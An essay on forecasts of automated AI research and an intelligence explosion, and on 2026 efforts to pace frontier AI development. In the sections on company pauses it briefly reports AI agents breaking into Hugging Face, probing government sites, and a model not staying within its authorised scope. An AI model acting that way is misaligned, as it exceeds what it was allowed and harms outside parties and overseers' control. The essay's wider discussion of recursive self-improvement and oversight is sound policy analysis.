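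The thirty years ended in March 2023. The best models of that year succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. On its ordinary reading, the forecast was wrong. The essay's abstract makes the slightly different claim that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence by then. That claim is much harder to score, because nobody knows whether the chips of 2023 would have been enough with better software.

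Vinge's wider window has four years left as of December 2026. The singularity did not happen before 2005, so his early limit held. However, people may not agree on whether it has happened. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 5.9% said that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields, already existed.

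### When will AI take over AI research?

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*).

Clark relied on public benchmarks of the skills AI research requires. On CORE-Bench, where a system has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the top score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. He thinks AI can already do much, perhaps all, of the engineering in AI research. He expected full automation in 2028 rather than 2027 because research also requires some creativity, which AI had not yet shown "in a transformative and major way".

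His figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028 is about 43%. He added that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. That seems too strong, since he gives this outcome a 40% chance, and a shortage of chips could also cause the delay. Still, few forecasters say in advance what they would conclude from being wrong, as he did.

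The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In its next update, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is now twofold, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method forecasts an automated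 coder in May 2028.

Another member of the group gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered these figures from the model's estimates of 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought were too confident. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) tentatively extrapolates that by mid-2028 AI will be automating research projects that last months.

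### Will progress speed up?

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute about *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a company uses twice as much compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold. Respondents estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

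This is a threefold acceleration. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

Eight experts on AI forecasting gave acceleration a median probability of 20%. Ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record on general forecasting questions, gave it 8%. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18% and the experts to 20.5%, which would remove most of the gap. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the eight experts would think acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain far more sceptical.

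The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR warns that the medians are fragile because the survey had only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

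In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers a more direct question. They were to judge the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely. The question was about the effects of automation rather than its timing, so someone who expects automation in 2090 could still answer "quite likely".

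Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the interviewees said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

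The paper supports a weaker claim. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but the others did not necessarily expect it to happen, and 16 of the interviews include doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched models improve inside their companies, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, which also have a commercial interest in promising it. Academics faced pressure too, since some said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks. The sample can't show how common either view is, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on phrases such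 as "intelligence explosion".

### When will machines match people at everything?

In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has since asked several times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the year in which researchers expected the chance to reach 50%:

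| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The experts agreed much less about specific achievements. One quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

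### Why the forecasts are hard to compare

One person could hold both Clark's 60% and the superforecasters' 8%, because the forecasts are about different events. If an AI first trained its own successor in July 2028, Clark would be right, but METR's threefold acceleration would still require progress in the last six months of 2028 to run about nine times as fast as before. The latest possible two-year period for that acceleration begins in January 2027, so 18 months of it would already have passed at the usual pace.

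Clark's forecast also fits the 2042 date in AI Impacts' latest survey, but only if success in AI research spreads slowly to other work. Someone who expects automated research to improve every other ability within a year or two can't accept both dates. Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by separating automation, self-sustaining acceleration and an explosion to infinity, but most surveys cover only one of these or don't make clear how they are related.

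Forecasts can change with the wording of a question, even when the event seems the same. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers who were asked when machines could do every occupation gave 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. Yet machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap, though the definitions and the form of the questions differed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

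It also warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The AI Impacts survey may include too few, because it invited people who had published at six academic venues, where the leading companies now publish less. Only 10% of those invited replied.

Researchers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has already happened. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% said it already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Playtech describes the question as covering systems that help to create better versions of themselves with reduced human involvement, while Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes that involvement as "minimal". Many of today's systems would meet a loose reading of Playtech's description, but few would meet Alliancy's.

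### How the choice of trend changes the date

Many forecasts extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at about 3.5 months, while Anthropic puts it at four months recently, down from seven. The table shows when models would reach time horizons of a working month (170 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) at each rate.

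| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

The choice of trend moves the later date by more than two years, and nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be enough to automate research. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that changing the doubling time in Kokotajlo's model from 4 months to 4.5 moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder from June to October 2028. Also requiring the much longer horizon that Lifland thinks necessary moves it to December 2029.

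The method based on coding speed doesn't require deciding which horizon is enough, but its result depends on the size of today's speed-up. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a fourfold speed-up, which Anthropic's staff estimated, gives September 2027. A 1.4-fold speed-up, the bottom of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, gives December 2028.

A forecast can depend more on the structure of its model than on the data. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same group reports that its median for full coding automation had shifted by roughly three to five years since April 2025, mainly because it had improved how it modelled automated research, and less because of new evidence.

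In August 2026, Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, coding speed and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date. This is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the parameters for all three. His group acknowledges that it may have chosen values that confirmed its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results before choosing.

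### What people can score before an explosion

Short-range forecasts of what AI can do are the easiest to check, and several have turned out too cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and train it further by itself. By spring 2026, agents were doing this with small models on a benchmark, though with poorer results than human experts. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. About a month later she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

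Kokotajlo's group made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research. In August 2026 the group judged that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group graded its own work, and the result depends on which measures it included. It also counted some clear misses, such as the scenario's expectation that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026.

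The AI Impacts dates moved earlier in every survey, which is some evidence that the forecasters update too slowly. If they could have expected to move their dates earlier again, they should have done so already. But part of the shift may come from a change in who answered, since AI Impacts surveyed researchers from two academic venues in 2022 and six in 2023.

Forecasters who predict every coding benchmark score correctly could still be wrong about acceleration, because they could misjudge how much harder new ideas become to find. A more useful forecast for acceleration would be whether each additional ECI point raises research effort by roughly 15%, the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculate, since companies could measure this before any explosion.

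METR's question has a deadline at the end of 2028, but scoring it requires experts to judge when two very different models are equally capable. The result may also be weak evidence of which group forecast better. The Brier scores for the experts' median and the superforecasters' median will be 0.04 and 0.006 if no acceleration happens, which are both very good, and 0.64 and 0.85 if it does, which are both bad.

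Other forecasts have conditions that may never come true. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by governments would not make its forecast wrong. Nobody can test the argument in the 2023 AI Impacts question until AI does nearly all research, or the forecasts of extreme events after an acceleration until one happens. Outsiders might also learn late that a company had automated its research, because 17 of the 25 researchers in the interviews expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for their own use.

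## Could people prevent or slow an intelligence explosion?

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and Vinge would have thought that a safe assumption. He wrote in 1993 that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected built-in safety rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

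### What the competition argument assumes

Vinge's argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two companies must each choose to slow down or race. The table shows one company's score for each outcome, first when neither worries about disaster and then when both believe that a race by either or both of them creates a risk that lowers each company's score by 2 points.

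| Company's choice | No fear: rival slows | No fear: rival races | Fear: rival slows | Fear: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without fear, each company scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2, though they would each get 3 if both slowed down. With fear, each company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or slows down. On these numbers, a company should slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

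So, contrary to what Vinge wrote, fear can change the outcome if rivals can check on one another. It is also harder to count on a slowdown when there are more rivals. A company that is 90% sure each of five rivals will slow down is only 59% sure that all of them will, if they decide independently. Vinge's "it will" therefore holds only if there are several capable rivals, they have no good way to verify a promise, and none of them is frightened enough to give up the prize.

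### Companies that paused alone

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach led OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, the kind that prepares models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

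The September pause was broader. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), OpenAI said it would resume training its most capable models only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

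Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from that month to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The company also barred each new frontier model from doing research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work.

| Step in 2026 | Who decided | Length | Legally binding? |
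|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, through export controls | Several weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI's August training pause | OpenAI alone | Two weeks | No |
| OpenAI's September training pause | OpenAI alone | No end date announced | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI alone | No new date announced | No |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | Anthropic alone | At least six weeks | No |
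| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic alone | 14 days for each new model | No |

The first row comes from Fortune (2026), which also reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Governments can evidently stop a release, but neither measure stopped the companies from using their models internally to build the next ones, which is where an improvement loop would run.

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence against Vinge, because a company whose agents attack outsiders has reasons to stop whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told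 Fortune (2026) after the summer's pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and could not rely on ad hoc decisions.

### Employees and executives ask for a common brake

In late July, employees of the leading companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the letter described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for a pause.

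The signatories thus accepted Vinge's premise about competition but disagreed with him that verification has to stay weak. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a similar appeal in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face attack. The other was that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, which is a stronger claim than the published measurements support. He proposed three steps:

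- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. These promises matter for the two-thirds threshold because an evaluator inside a rival's offices can confirm that the rival has slowed down, but they do little to reassure an American company about a Chinese one.

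Amodei also said he had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two spent studying them would greatly reduce the risk.

### Washington and Beijing

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for that view, since he also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's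 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Both governments nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). An incident channel can alert each side that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

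Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help verify an agreed pace of AI development, but the accord doesn't set one.

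By early December 2026, no law or treaty limited how fast a company could automate its research. Vinge's premises about rivals and verification had held up well. His claim about fear remained untested because the leaders of the two most important governments had shown little fear.

### The September warning

On 28 September, Chan and colleagues published the fullest case for preparing. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki and Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

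They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. It would come from a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce that builds their successors. They focus on software, where the feedback is fastest.

One estimate of the AI research workforce starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while AI companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may well be wrong for the first ones.

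Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. They quantify mainly the first. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, they take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, so their ratio, r, is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

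That result is fragile, because economists usually put λ below 1. If λ were 0.75 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 30 months. The calculation also leaves out compute, and including it brings Ho and Whitfill's own estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and say that the true r could be lower or higher than existing estimates. They think automation has not yet brought AI research to the threshold for an explosion but is probably approaching it. Their extrapolation to months-long projects by mid-2028 assumes that METR's time horizon will keep doubling about every three months, their estimate of the recent trend.

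They worry that society could not adapt at such speed. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. They also expect people to lose the practice and expertise needed to oversee AI research, and fear that one state or company could gain enough advantage to escape the usual checks on its power.

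Their policy proposals fall under three priorities:

- **Visibility.** Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, how much of the research AI does, and what goes wrong with internal systems. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.
- **Steering and constraint.** Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres. They could also develop tools for verifying international agreements before anyone signs one, and subsidise safety research.
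- **Preparation.** Governments would write emergency plans, learn to use AI safely in their own decisions, strengthen defences against biological attacks, and set legal limits on official uses of AI.

Much of this would be useful even if no explosion came. The constraints are the exception because they could delay medical treatments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

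### How much time a waiting period would buy

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader power to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

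In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time. With a 60-day wait, at most six generations fit into a year, and with a 90-day wait at most four. If each generation doubled algorithmic efficiency, efficiency could still rise 64-fold in a year with the shorter wait and 16-fold with the longer one.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay with the AI Futures Project's model. It generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

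| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week postponement of Anthropic's training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are subject to the model's uncertainties, but the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the dates.

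Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies may spend on AI research. In the simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, so if λ is 0.75, halving the compute would cut the growth rate by about 40%. If r were above 1, progress would still accelerate from that lower rate, so a lasting slowdown might need a cap that falls over time.

### Objections from both sides

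Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, responded to Amodei's second essay by arguing that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reproduced, he complained that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expected large companies to write the rules and shut out smaller ones. The first objection applies to any strong power to block models. Lifland accepts that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but would rather a government made them than companies assessing their own products.

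Others doubt that anyone will give up the money. Axios estimated that expectations about AI influence about 40% of the American stock market. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that ideas will become much harder to find has a different reason to object to a law. Progress would slow without one, and a delay would only postpone the benefits. The evidence on r is too weak to show whether Thorstad is right, so the case for slowing AI development depends partly on how much harm could come from waiting to find out.

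Some critics want to slow AI much more than Amodei does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to raise safety standards across it, because a leading company also speeds up its rivals. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed.

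Their disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. Amodei estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months at most, which is enough time for a few waiting periods. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe requires many years of slower progress. If he is right, the American lead is far too short, and only an agreement that China also keeps could provide enough time.
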